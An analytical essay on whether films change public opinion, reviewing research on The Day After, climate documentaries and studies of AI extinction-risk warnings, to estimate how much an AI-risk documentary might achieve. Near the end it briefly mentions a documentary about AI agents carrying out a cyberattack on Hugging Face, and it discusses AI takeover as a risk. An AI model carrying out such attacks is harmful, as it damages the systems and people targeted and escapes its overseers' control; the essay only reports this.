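Selective exposure probably mattered less than usual with an audience this large, but it still occurred. McClenney and colleagues found that people who felt they had some control over political events were more likely to watch, but found no effect of watching. Comparing viewers with non-viewers without accounting for who chose to watch might therefore have made it seem that the film gave people this sense of control.

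The predictions were also inflated. Activists wanted a recruiting tool and conservatives wanted a reason to attack ABC, so both had an interest in saying the film would transform opinion. Newspapers repeated these predictions, and after the broadcast they often led their reports with the most distraught viewers.

### Factual films

If viewers discounted *The Day After* because it was fiction, a documentary might have had more effect. Donald Granberg and Norman Faye (1972) studied a short documentary that Fiske calls *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, made from footage that Japanese crews had shot in the ruins. According to Fiske, it made people more anxious and reduced their desire to survive a nuclear war, but didn't affect their policy preferences. These results closely resemble those for *The Day After*, though they come from one study of a film much shorter than a feature documentary.

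There is less evidence about how better-known films affected their audiences. Peter Watkins made *The War Game* for the BBC in 1965, using actors, captions and a newsreel style to show a nuclear attack on Kent. The BBC refused to broadcast it until 1985, saying it was too horrifying for television. Early audiences saw it in cinemas and at anti-nuclear meetings instead, and it won an Oscar as a documentary, although its scenes were staged. These viewers had sought the film out, so even a good survey of them would have shown little about a television audience.

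*If You Love This Planet* (1982), a Canadian short, is mostly a lecture by the physician Helen Caldicott. The US Justice Department required distributors to label it as political propaganda, which brought it a lot of publicity. *Threads*, which the BBC broadcast in 1984, is a drama about an attack on Sheffield with a documentary-style narrator. Few studies compared viewers' attitudes before and after watching these three films. The actions of the BBC and the Justice Department are good evidence that officials feared the films would influence people, but officials also feared this about *The Day After*.

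### Reagan's private viewing

A film might matter without moving the public if it moved a national leader. Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary, as quoted on the fan-written site TV Tropes, that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to keep a deterrent and make sure that nuclear war never happened.

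The entry is excellent evidence of how Reagan felt but weaker evidence of a change in policy, because he had supported deterrence before he saw the film. Overpeck reports that Reagan then sped up the missile defence research he had announced that March and insisted on placing new missiles in Europe. Overpeck concludes that the film had "no immediately noticeable impact" on foreign policy.

Craig (2023), in an article also called *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". The political scientist Beth Fischer made a similar case in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). The dates fit reasonably well, as Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984.

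But that autumn was frightening for other reasons, and WNYC Studios' *The Day After, Today* lists three. Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and a NATO exercise in November led Soviet forces to prepare for a real war. The false alarm didn't become public until the 1990s, so it can't have influenced Reagan. The attack on the airliner certainly did, and reports of Soviet alarm over the exercise may have too. Reagan also attended a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war plans within weeks of seeing the film.

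Other historians, such as Paul Lettow (2005), argue that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for decades. If so, the film may have strengthened a conviction he already had, much as it did for ordinary viewers.

The claim that *The Day After* led to disarmament is even harder to support. The National Interest's *In 1983, Nearly 100 Million American's Witnessed What a Nuclear War Would Look Like* reports that the biographer Edmund Morris speculated about a link with the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. But the treaty came four years after the film. By then, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power with his own reasons for wanting an agreement, and there had been huge protests in Europe.

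American opinion had also begun to shift before *The Day After* aired. According to NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, support for higher defence spending fell by half between 1980 and 1982 and continued to fall until 1985. Anyone who compared only 1980 with 1985 could easily credit the film with a decline that had already begun.

*The Day After* probably affected Reagan, who watched it at Camp David, and a small effect on a president can matter more than a large one on a million voters. But we can't know how much the film mattered without knowing what he would have done if he hadn't seen it.

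### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Day After* was less successful than Trippenbach and colleagues suppose. They think its success doesn't transfer to AI because the film drew on living memories of wartime bombing, and their evidence for that success is Schofield and Pavelchak's study. The study found stronger intentions to act, but also a weaker sense of efficacy and reactions that were "depressive in nature". There was also no detectable change in policy views.

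More than half of the Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the Second World War. When researchers asked people to describe a nuclear war, their answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and more about ruined buildings than injured people. Most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who carried on with normal life despite a one-in-three chance of dying from it.

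Memories of the Second World War were fresher in 1965 than in 1983, yet Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes 1963 to the late 1970s as a long period of public indifference to nuclear weapons. Familiarity with a danger isn't enough to mobilise people. It may still help, though, and a director depicting an AI takeover has no equivalent of the footage from Hiroshima.

*The Day After* had a far larger audience than *The AI Doc*, which sold roughly one cinema ticket for every thousand people who watched the earlier film. On the night of the broadcast, 62% of the televisions in use in America were showing *The Day After*. Three networks dominated viewing then, and The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* notes that television seldom produces such shared events now.

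That huge audience makes the film a good test of Tristan Harris's theory about common knowledge. Nearly everyone knew that nearly everyone else had seen or heard about it, and most people already wanted a freeze. If people hold back mainly because they think they are alone, the broadcast in November 1983 should have led to a surge of political action. Instead, it led to requests for leaflets, some well-attended vigils and a few weeks of conversation. A year later, Reagan won 49 states against Mondale, who supported the freeze.

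The freeze movement also had advantages that AI campaigners lack. It had local branches across the country, which viewers could join, and a demand that fitted into one sentence. The House of Representatives had passed a freeze resolution six months before the broadcast. *The AI Doc* does ask its audience to support a treaty, which *The Day After* never did, so it avoids one likely reason the earlier film didn't change policy views. But an international agreement on AI is harder to picture than a halt to building warheads.

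An AI film may have more room to persuade than *The Day After* did. Hardly anyone in 1983 needed convincing that nuclear war would be terrible, whereas only about a quarter of American voters now think AI is likely to cause extinction. An effective film could raise that figure. But *The Day After* most clearly changed how people imagined the aftermath of a nuclear war, and Adams's team found no change in how likely they thought a war was. A film about AI could similarly give people a much more vivid picture of losing control of AI without making them think it more likely.

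AI documentaries also seem likely to influence leaders differently than nuclear war films did. Reagan commanded one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, and *The Day After* showed him what using it might do to a town in Kansas. Control over advanced AI is spread across several companies and governments. Three of the people running those companies appear in *The AI Doc*, so they knew its central argument before its release. A documentary would be more likely to influence a president or senator who has never thought seriously about losing control of AI.

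## What climate documentaries changed, and for how long

Most researchers who studied *The Day After* stopped questioning viewers within weeks of the broadcast. Some researchers who studied climate films questioned viewers again months later, and one counted what people bought. The climate studies also cover more documentaries, so they give the best available estimate of how much of a film's effect would remain when a law came to a vote.

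### *An Inconvenient Truth*

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is largely a filmed lecture by Al Gore, the former American vice-president, on the evidence for climate change and its likely consequences. It opened across the United States in June and had taken more than $20 million by the end of September. Several countries considered it for schools, which led to a court case in England. Gore ends with a general call to action. Specific suggestions, such as changing a light bulb and checking the car's tyres, appear only during the credits.

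Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, surveyed cinemagoers and students. Watching the film increased their knowledge of climate change, their concern about it and their willingness to cut their own emissions. But according to The Conversation, few had followed through when Nolan asked about their behaviour a month later. They may have said they were willing partly out of politeness, because the film had just asked them to act.

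Geoffrey Beattie and colleagues (2011) showed British participants clips instead of the whole film. The clips made participants feel worse but also more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on* and McCormick, Aldous and Yarbrough (2024), in *Joy*. The information didn't make them feel less responsible for global warming or less concerned about it, an effect the team was testing for because an earlier survey had found both attitudes among better-informed people. Beattie's team measured attitudes and mood, so their results can't show whether anybody changed a habit.

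*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) used sales records instead of questionnaires to test whether *An Inconvenient Truth* persuaded people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects that reduce emissions. The records covered 12,902 purchases from Carbonfund, an American non-profit, between March 2006 and March 2008. Jacobsen also obtained a list of the 1,389 postal districts where cinemas had shown the film. If the film had this effect, sales should have risen more within ten miles of those districts than further away.

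In June and July 2006, sales near cinemas showing the film rose by about 50% relative to sales elsewhere, with estimates from 45% to 63% depending on the statistical model. Sales in the two areas had followed similar trends before the film opened and did so again after it left. Cinemas don't choose their films at random, and this one played more in liberal areas, but the effect was no smaller in conservative ones. By October, the difference had fallen to nearly nothing.

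Purchases could have fallen even if people were still interested. Most of the offsets covered a full year, so someone who bought one in June had no reason to buy another in September, and by then few new viewers were coming out of cinemas. A better test of whether the effect lasted is June and July 2007, when those purchases were due for renewal. Jacobsen found no second rise then, though Carbonfund didn't remind customers that their year was up, which may have reduced renewals.

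Jacobsen calculated that the film led to only 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund, worth about $16,000. If a quarter of those buyers had renewed, they would have added about 45 purchases over two months in which Carbonfund probably made around a thousand sales. The study could easily have missed an increase that small, so it rules out a high renewal rate but not a modest one.

The share of Americans who believed human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% in June 2006 to 50% in July, according to Pew Research Center polls cited by Jacobsen. At about $6.50 a ticket, the takings of *An Inconvenient Truth* come to roughly 3.5 million admissions, or less than 2% of American adults. Even if every viewer had arrived unconvinced and left convinced, the national figure would have risen by less than two points. The publicity around the film could have changed more minds than the film itself,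 and the two polls may have differed partly by chance.

### Fifteen months with the audience of *The Age of Stupid*

The longest study of a climate film's audience was of *The Age of Stupid* (2009), and it began in the foyer of an Edinburgh cinema. In the film, Pete Postlethwaite plays an old man in the ruined world of 2055 who watches footage from 2008 and asks why nobody acted. The footage is real documentary material, and its subjects include a wind-farm developer and a man who lost his home in Hurricane Katrina. The film's makers wanted "to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists".

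In Howell's (2011) study, *Lights, camera … action?*, 241 people filled in one questionnaire before the film and another straight after it, and 162 of them answered a third 10 to 14 weeks later. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, reports a final round after about 15 months, which 104 of them completed.

Immediately after the film, viewers felt more motivated and more able to act on climate change. By the third questionnaire, both feelings had returned to their original levels. Among the 104 people who completed every round, agreement with "I can do something" rose from 89% to 94% after the film, then fell to 88% and finally 87%.

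The film also made some people feel that they should be doing more. The share who said they already did as much as they could fell from 66% to 52%, then rose to 60% at the three-month follow-up and 64.5% at 15 months. About 40% of the change remained at three months and about 10% at 15. These figures are rough because each percentage point represents one person.

Howell had more trouble measuring concern. Before the film, 82% of the audience were already "very concerned" about climate change, the highest answer available, and afterwards 83% were. When Howell asked directly in the second questionnaire, 83% said their concern had grown. Either the scale was too short to register a real increase or viewers overstated the change because they liked the film. Most viewers also thought devastation on the film's scale was likely by 2055, but Howell asked that question only afterwards, so it is unclear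 how many already believed this before the film.

Of the 162 people in the first follow-up, 60% said they were doing at least one thing differently because of the film, and 20 (12%) said it had led them to message a politician. That is far higher than the rate calculated from the invented fractions for *The AI Doc*, but more than a third of this audience already belonged to a climate campaign.

There are good reasons to discount these reports. Twenty people had said that, because of the film, they would not fly for their holidays that year. By the final round, nine of them had done so, almost exactly as many as Howell would have expected if the intention had made no difference. People who had decided against flying for other reasons were much more likely to keep to their decision. Memories had also shifted by 15 months, when many people credited the film with habits, such as drying clothes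 on a rack, that they had earlier attributed to something else.

### Sceptical films and a disaster film

Films can also reduce concern about the environment, and Tobias Greitemeyer (2013) found that they did this more easily than they raised it. According to Psykologtidsskriftet, the journal of Norway's psychologists, he randomly assigned 97 students in Innsbruck to watch one of three films. Thirty-three watched *Children of the Flood*, about the deadly results of melting ice, 36 watched *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, which disputes that humans are warming the planet, and the rest watched a film about life in Laos. Those who saw the sceptical film then had more negative attitudes to the environment than the others. *Children of the Flood* made no detectable difference. A second experiment, with 92 students and different films, gave much the same result.

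The Psychologist reported Greitemeyer's study as evidence that sceptical films have more influence. The finding that the sceptical film did harm looks fairly solid, because Sander van der Linden (2015) found a similar effect in a study of 316 people that used only two minutes of the *Swindle*. According to the Real Good Center, people exposed to the film's claims were likely to conclude that global warming is a hoax. The finding that *Children of the Flood* had no effect is much weaker, because with about 30 students per group, Greitemeyer could have missed an effect of half a standard deviation, which is larger than the usual effect of stories.

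Familiarity might also explain the difference. Austrian students had presumably heard many times that the climate was warming, whereas the claim that scientists had misled them was new. If novelty matters, films warning about AI may have more effect than those warning about climate change, because most people still don't expect AI to cause extinction.

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a Hollywood disaster film in which the climate collapses in days, and scientists objected to much of it. Anthony Leiserowitz (2004) studied its American viewers and found that they were more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act. Howell compared his study with four others of the film. Two in Britain also found more concern, but results for motivation were mixed. Nobody established whether viewers did anything as a result.

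*The Day After Tomorrow* differed most from *The Age of Stupid* in its audience. Only 5% of one British audience came to *The Day After Tomorrow* out of interest in climate change or environmental films. In Germany, 36% gave interest in the climate as a reason, and nearly as many said they liked disaster movies. For *The Age of Stupid*, 78% came at least partly out of interest in or concern about climate change. Another British audience, asked before seeing *The Day After Tomorrow* to divide an imaginary £1,000 among five good causes, gave climate change the least. Fiction isn't obviously more persuasive per viewer, but it can reach people whose minds could still be changed, and a thriller about AI might do the same.

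### What newer studies add

Since 2020, researchers have run more randomised experiments, and some have followed up with participants later. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* reports the experiment closest to ordinary viewing. The researchers recruited 1,014 people to test an episode of the American political drama *Madam Secretary*, in which a typhoon threatens to destroy the island nation of Nauru and American officials must evacuate its whole population. They surveyed participants before viewing, immediately afterwards, and again after 3 to 5 days and 7 to 10 days. The episode increased belief in climate change and support for government action, among other effects. The effects tended to shrink, but many were still present in the final survey. *Small Screen, Big Impact*, by Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues, describes them as lasting "even two weeks", a slight overstatement because the follow-up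 ended on day ten.

Effects were weaker in studies that waited longer to measure them. Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* describes an experiment in which people read one of two short stories about climate change or an unrelated story by David Foster Wallace. The climate stories had small to medium effects on how concerned readers were about climate change and how high a priority they considered it, but the researchers could no longer detect these effects a month later. Action for the Climate Emergency, an American campaign group, tested short videos about the economic benefits of clean energy and found that, after a month, the effect remained only among people who had started out neutral.

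The most impressive result for behaviour comes from a cartoon that cost about $11,000. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an experiment with almost 6,000 Americans who already accepted that humans cause climate change. Some learned about the Inflation Reduction Act, the large climate law of 2022. Others learned about the law and then watched the five-minute cartoon, in which a young woman's dog dies in a heatwave and she helps organise a march that forces the government to act.

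Facts about the law alone barely changed people's belief that government responds to citizens and didn't make them more likely to act. Adding the story raised that belief by half a standard deviation, donations to climate lobbying groups by 19% and searches for information about nearby marches by 54%. The effects were still strong one to four days later, in a survey that participants didn't know was connected. But the story had no detectable effect on whether people emailed Congress, one of the main things viewers of *The AI Doc* are asked to do.

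One newer study conflicts with Howell's findings. Bondi and colleagues (2021) showed *The Human Element*, a documentary about climate change in America, to 129 students at two colleges, and 96 answered again after nine weeks. NAAEE's *Climate change film positively impacts student responses to climate change* reports that concern and motivation were still higher than before the film, while optimism was lower. Half of the students, chosen at random, received regular emails linking to a website with more climate material. The emails improved only their understanding, so they don't explain why concern stayed higher.

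The film may not explain the result, because every student saw it, which left no group for comparison, and climate disasters were in the news that year. The students also attended private colleges and had volunteered by answering an advertisement for a climate film.

Other recent work is less useful for measuring how long effects last. McCormick, Aldous and Yarbrough randomly assigned 352 people to one of three film or television extracts and asked about green actions four weeks later. People who had felt joy, or to a lesser degree fear, reported more actions. But the study had no comparison group watching an unrelated film, and it didn't randomly assign who felt joy. *Can Climate Skeptics Be Convinced?* (2020) did use a comparison group, and one version of its three-minute nature video raised environmental concern among climate sceptics.

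Surveys of people who had already chosen to watch are even harder to interpret. In UIC Today's *Bringing people together on climate change*, researchers who showed climate documentary videos to 2,015 people report that the most absorbed viewers felt most at risk. Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, found a similar link for a 2021 Netflix satire about a comet, though sympathetic viewers may have been more easily absorbed. Marshall and Lu, in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, report that reactions to the film split by party.

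| Study | Belief | Worry | Policy support | Behaviour | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan, *An Inconvenient Truth* | Knowledge rose | Rose | – | Willingness rose | Little action after a month |
| Beattie, clips from the same film | – | Mood worsened | – | Motivation rose | – |
| Jacobsen, the same film | – | – | – | Offset purchases up about 50% | No renewals detected after a year |
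| Howell, *The Age of Stupid* | No earlier measure | Scale hardly moved | – | Motivation rose; 60% later reported an action | Motivation back to its old level after 10–14 weeks |
| Greitemeyer, warning films | No change in environmental attitudes | – | – | – | – |
| Greitemeyer, sceptical films | Environmental attitudes worsened | – | – | – | – |
| Leiserowitz, *The Day After Tomorrow* | – | Rose | – | Motivation rose | – |
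| Bondi, *The Human Element* | Understanding rose | Rose | – | Motivation rose | Still raised after 9 weeks |
| *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* | Rose | Rose | Rose | – | Often present after 7–10 days |
| Literary Hub, short stories | Rose | Rose | – | – | Not detectable after a month |
| Page and colleagues, cartoon | Faith in citizen action up 0.5 SD | – | – | Donations up 19% | Strong after 1–4 days |

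The newer experiments used proper comparison groups, which most of the older studies lacked, and they confirm that a film or story can change beliefs and feelings straight away. They also mostly confirm that the change shrinks over time. The column for policy support is nearly empty, and this gap matters because campaigners want to change policy. Pooled experiments on climate messages generally show smaller effects on policy support than on belief that the climate is changing.

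### Why behaviour fades faster than belief

In a review of the research for the British film and television industry, Albert (2023) found that climate content raises concern fairly easily, but that changes in behaviour are usually short-lived. Someone who learns from Gore that carbon dioxide traps heat can go on believing it without effort, and later news will probably repeat it. But taking the train instead of a cheap flight is a new decision every summer, with a new price. The review suggests aiming at habits, which people repeat without deciding each time, and showing the content more than once.

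People who are willing to act on climate change, or who come to believe in it more strongly, often don't act, so there is no change in behavior to fade. In a survey that Page and colleagues cite, 28% of American voters said they were willing to contact officials about climate change, but only 8% said they had done so in the past year. In a 63-country experiment, short climate messages shifted beliefs slightly but didn't get people to do more of a tedious task that paid for trees.

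In the Edinburgh audience, 71% of those who wanted to do more campaigning blamed lack of time. About half of those who wanted to do more about home energy blamed the cost, and several were tenants who couldn't insulate their rented homes. Hardly anyone said there was no point. A grant or a cheaper train ticket might have helped these people, but a more moving film wouldn't have helped much.

Practical help after the film seems to make a difference. NAAEE's *The Connection Between Environmental Documentary Viewing and Conservation Behavior* describes an experiment in which some students received Facebook posts, help sheets or both after watching an environmental documentary. Ten weeks later, only those groups reported any improvement in their behaviour. *Influencing pro-environmental behaviors through visual arts*, a research review, describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds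 that some behaviours fell below their starting level among viewers who got no help. On this evidence, The Human Movement, the campaign attached to *The AI Doc*, is a sensible idea, and what it sends people afterwards will probably achieve more than the film alone.

A weakness of comparing belief with behaviour is that few studies measure both. The viewers in Howell's study lost their extra motivation within three months but said they had kept most of their new habits. Either the habits lasted longer than the motivation that started them, or the viewers gave the film too much credit. The flying results make the second explanation more likely.

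### Who was in the cinema

Studies that recruit people in a cinema foyer sample an audience that chose to see the film. In Edinburgh, 62% of participants had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on climate change, so a small average change among them doesn't show that the film would fail with others.

The film might change behaviour more in a less committed audience. Howell counted how many green actions people already took for reasons other than the film. Five of the 11 people who took few reported at least five new actions because of the film, compared with none of the 19 who took the most. This is partly because people who have done little have more left to start, but it also suggests that the Edinburgh audience was close to the least useful one for measuring the film's potential.

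Self-selection can also inflate a result if ticket buyers are more receptive than other people, and it affects follow-up surveys too. People who answered Howell's last questionnaire had been more concerned and motivated at the outset than those who dropped out, so comparing the whole first group with those who remained overstates how much of the effect lasted. About 27% of the rise in "I can do something" seems to remain after three months when everyone is included, but none remains among people who answered every questionnaire.

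Jacobsen's method avoids most of this because it counts purchases by everyone who lived near a cinema. But it still measures only the film's effect on people who chose to see it and anyone they talked to. Nobody has yet shown a full-length climate documentary to one random sample of the public and something else to another, then questioned both groups six months later.

### How much of the effect lasts

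A reasonable estimate is that 10% to 50% of the immediate change in belief and worry remains after two to three months, with 25% as the best guess. If a film raised belief in catastrophic AI risk by five percentage points among its viewers, between half a point and two and a half points would remain.

The low end is based on Howell's audience, which showed no detectable effect after three months, and on the climate short stories, which had none after one month. It shouldn't be zero, because small effects are hard to detect. If a film has an immediate effect of 0.3 standard deviations and a quarter of it remains, a researcher would need about 2,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting what remains. No climate study that followed up after a month or more had close to that many people per group.

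The high end allows for *The Human Element*, for Howell's viewers, who kept 40% of their sense that they should do more, and for the *Madam Secretary* effects that persisted after a week. A figure above 50% would require relying on a study with no comparison group or assuming that effects stop shrinking after day ten. For behaviour that people have to pay for or repeat, 0% to 20% is more realistic. The only figures for attitudes after more than a year, from about a hundred people in Edinburgh, suggest that a tenth or less of the change remains.

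### Where climate and AI differ

All of these numbers concern climate change, which scientists have measured for decades. *The Age of Stupid* includes an 82-year-old French mountain guide who has watched his glaciers retreat by more than 150 metres. A viewer who forgets the film will still live through the next heatwave and read that it broke a record. Nobody can measure progress towards an AI takeover in that way. Test scores show that AI systems are becoming more capable, but people can see that as good news. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face may become reminders, though they happen irregularly and can go largely unnoticed.

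Viewers of climate documentaries also know what they can do themselves, even if they don't do it. Eating less meat or turning down the heating cuts a person's emissions a little even if nobody else joins in. A worried viewer of *The AI Doc* can't reduce the risk at home. The film asks for political action, which achieves something only if many others take it too, and the cartoon about the climate march raised people's faith in protest but didn't get them to write to Congress.

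Organisations also matter because they can turn a viewer's feeling into a lasting commitment. Climate groups were well established when these films came out, as was the nuclear freeze movement, so a motivated viewer could join one that week. There are fewer AI campaign groups to join, which probably lowers the share of viewers who make a lasting commitment, but also leaves many more people to recruit.

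Klapper's exception for new issues could apply to AI, which would help a film's effects last. Most people had heard about climate change for years before researchers showed them a film, and their opinions may have reverted because they were already settled. A month after watching the clean-energy videos, only viewers who had started out neutral still showed an effect. If more people are neutral about AI, an AI documentary might keep more of its effect than *The Age of Stupid* did, which is a good reason not to assume the bottom of the range.

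## What studies of AI warnings have found

By early December 2026, searches of preprints, news sites and the wider web had found no published study that measured the effect of *The AI Doc*, or any other full-length AI film, on its viewers by questioning them before and after they watched it.

The closest evidence comes from studies of people who read articles or headlines, watched short videos or attended a public event of about an hour. These studies are about AI itself, so their findings don't depend on how closely AI resembles nuclear war or climate change. But most had no comparison group, and none included a follow-up weeks later.

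### Articles and short videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that aims to inform the public about extinction risks, began testing AI warnings in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It recruited ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group read an article or watched a video and answered the same questions before and after. The material included a short Vox explainer, a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

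The Observatory asked participants to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counted them as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up. An average of 40% did so, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The awareness figures were almost bound to look impressive, because participants had just read that AI might wipe out humanity when they were asked to name three things that might do so. The Observatory also counted everyone whose answer moved up without subtracting those whose answer moved down, so some of the 40% may just have been wavering. The probability estimates are more useful because decreases offset increases.

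In April 2023, the Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items, again showing each to 50 people, all American. It added a scale of concern from 0 to 10, on which the average rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Estimates of the probability of extinction rose by 4 to 11 points. The largest rise came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for shutting down AI development.

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. Awareness rose in 52% of people who saw an item from *The Economist* but only about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. But each group had only 50 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 41 percentage points. The messages also differed. One Fox News video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, while people in the CNN group heard Stuart Russell explain why AI experiments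 had to be paused.

Longer articles tended to raise awareness more, and so did longer videos, though the tendency was weaker. This is the only hint in these studies about the effect of length. It rests on 14 items, with some large exceptions, so it would be rash to extend the trend to a feature film.

Neither round included a delayed survey. The Observatory noted that about half of such effects had persisted in earlier research, but based on the studies of climate films, half is at the top of the plausible range and a quarter is nearer the middle.

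The Observatory's immediate effects would probably also have looked smaller with a comparison group. Hoes and Gilardi used one and found that headlines about existential risk raised AI's perceived capability for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is roughly 0.2 standard deviations if answers varied about as much as they usually do on such scales, whereas the Observatory's participants became more concerned by 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. An article is a stronger warning than five headlines, which explains some of the difference. Some of the rest may come from asking people the same question before and after the warning.

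Hoes and Gilardi also realised after their first experiment that their question mixed two ideas, because it asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each harm. A person can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi later asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately. For existential risks, the main text of their paper reports a rise only in perceived capability.

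### An hour at Harvard

The event closest in length to a documentary was held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, sixteen days before *The AI Doc* opened. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes drawing out the argument and raising objections, such as whether AI trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier systems would have. The audience asked questions for about the last 13 minutes.

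Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 people, about half of those who attended, gave before and after the event. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The paper's abstract gives the median estimate, which rose more, from 50% to 70%. But people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people moving to the next range could shift the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down.

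The people who changed most were newcomers to the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | −4 points |

Newcomers didn't start with noticeably lower estimates than anyone else, so they weren't just catching up. This is the best direct support for the view that AI warnings can still change many people's minds, as Klapper's exception for new issues would suggest. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people whose opinions had just changed might well have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand.

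Outside news is very unlikely to have changed people's answers within an hour, but politeness may have. Both of the study's authors had just been on stage, and Soares is president of MIRI, which is campaigning for a worldwide halt. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to be polite, but people may still have felt that the speaker deserved a higher number. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who left early or lost interest were the least persuaded, the average rise is overstated.

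This audience was also more worried about AI than the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% on a similar question about the probability of extinction, about a third of this audience's starting figure. Part of that gap comes from the wording, because the Harvard respondents had to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded". Someone who expected governments to step in could answer 70% and still expect humanity to survive.

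The six-point rise is a change in the average estimate of the risk, not in the share of people who believe in it. The share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%, and a different cut-off would give a different figure.

### What readers of catastrophe articles came to believe

A warning can also make people more pessimistic about AI in general without clearly making them more afraid of losing control of it. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Betty Li Hou and colleagues gave 100 Americans extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms, and kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. Afterwards, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The results on loss of control neither showed a change nor ruled one out.

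Hou's team reported these results as Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if answers changed than if they didn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Both are strong evidence that answers changed, but they don't measure the size of the change. A small shift in nearly everybody's answers can produce a very large Bayes factor.

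The factor of 37 makes the result for safety testing look stronger than it is, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. The second set may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of the reading. The same problem affects the questions about loss of control, but not the one about society, which stayed the same. Another 718 people answered the same two sets of questions after reading neutral texts about AI. Comparing the two groups would have removed the problem, but Hou's team compared the catastrophe readers' answers only with their own earlier ones.

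The main experiment, which included those 718 people, tested the effect of human-like language. Some participants read that nobody understands how AI models "think", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little difference to their opinions, so a filmmaker's facts probably matter more than the verbs in the narration. But films can also make AI seem human in stronger ways. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) reports that the makers of the Netflix documentary *AI Gone Wild* used AI tools to give OpenAI's agents individual voices that expressed awe and surprise. Hou's experiment did not test how such voices affect an audience.

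| Study | Message | People | Comparison group | Change straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | Articles and short videos | 500 | None | Estimate of extinction up 6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | Articles and short videos | 350 | None | Estimate up 4 to 11 points; concern up 0.7 to 1.5 out of 10 |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | 10,800 across all groups | Yes | Perceived capability for catastrophe up about 0.25 on a five-point scale |
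| Kestin and Soares | Talk, conversation and questions | 89 | None | Estimate up 6 points |
| Hou and colleagues | Three articles | 97 | Not used for this test | Gloomier about AI and society; loss of control unclear |

Each of these messages shifted at least one measure in the expected direction. The three studies that report an average probability found similar increases, but none had a comparison group, and participants in all three may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

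### More people name AI without prompting

Repeated surveys track what the public believes, regardless of which messages people have seen. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who named AI, robots or computers when asked to list three possible causes of human extinction. That share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

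Each figure comes from about 300 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. With samples of that size, the true size of the latest rise, measured at ten points, could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. A real increase is therefore very likely, but it is less certain that the increase is speeding up. The Observatory also made an early arithmetic error, describing the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178% when the correct figure is 78%, or about five percentage points.

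The question mainly measures what comes to mind. A person who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity may list it third, while another who thinks the chance is 10% may leave it out because pandemics, nuclear war and climate change seem more likely. People could also start listing AI because they had stopped thinking about pandemics. Otto, who reported the December 2025 figure for the Observatory, called the method rough and doubted that 24% meant much by itself. Some participants hadn't taken every question seriously, and some had contradicted themselves.

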